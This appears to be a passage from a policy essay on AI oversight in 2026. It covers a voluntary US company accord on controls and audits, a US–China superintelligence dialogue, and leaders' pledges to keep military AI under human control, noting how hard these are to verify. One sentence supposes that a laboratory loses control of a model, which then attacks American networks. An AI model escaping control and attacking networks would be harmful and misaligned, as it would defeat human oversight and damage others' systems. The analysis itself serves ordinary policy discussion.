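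At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

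The accord could make the companies easier to inspect, but each hires its own auditor, and the published commitments concern controls, not speed. A company that broke its commitments would mainly damage its reputation, the weakest of the penalties above. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would let a court punish a company for breaking it. Even so, this administration seems unlikely to impose a binding rule that slows the companies down. According to Sputnik, Trump responded to the call for a slowdown by saying the United States cannot allow China to take the lead.

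#### The dialogue with China

The two governments took a first step themselves by agreeing to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents.

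Communication channels help when governments lack information. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that then attacked American networks, a call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as a deliberate attack. Channels do less to prevent broken promises, because either side can give assurances it won't keep. Patell and Guest think regular talks are still useful, because each side can learn whether the other believes its assurances or is considering a preventive attack, and because a government's intentions can change between meetings.

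Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, notes that the Americans had not explained whether a human must approve each strike or only the whole operation. It also says that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had said how anyone would monitor compliance.

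In Harack and colleagues' table, rules about AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify, and even five years of effort would make them only slightly easier to check. The presidents' understanding falls in this category. It may hold anyway, because neither army wants to lose control of its own weapons. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of whether the two governments would keep a promise that required them to give something up.

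They made less progress on chips, which inspectors can count. TechRadar reports that Washington had tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced processors through overseas data centres, and that Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the Nvidia chips still for sale as China tried to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors could not rely on American sales records and would need Beijing's help to count the chips.

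The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders at the same Asia-Pacific summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the United States and China may want to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to build mutual trust. Soybean trade can show that a government keeps bargains while it needs its partner, but not whether it would keep them once it no longer did. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.
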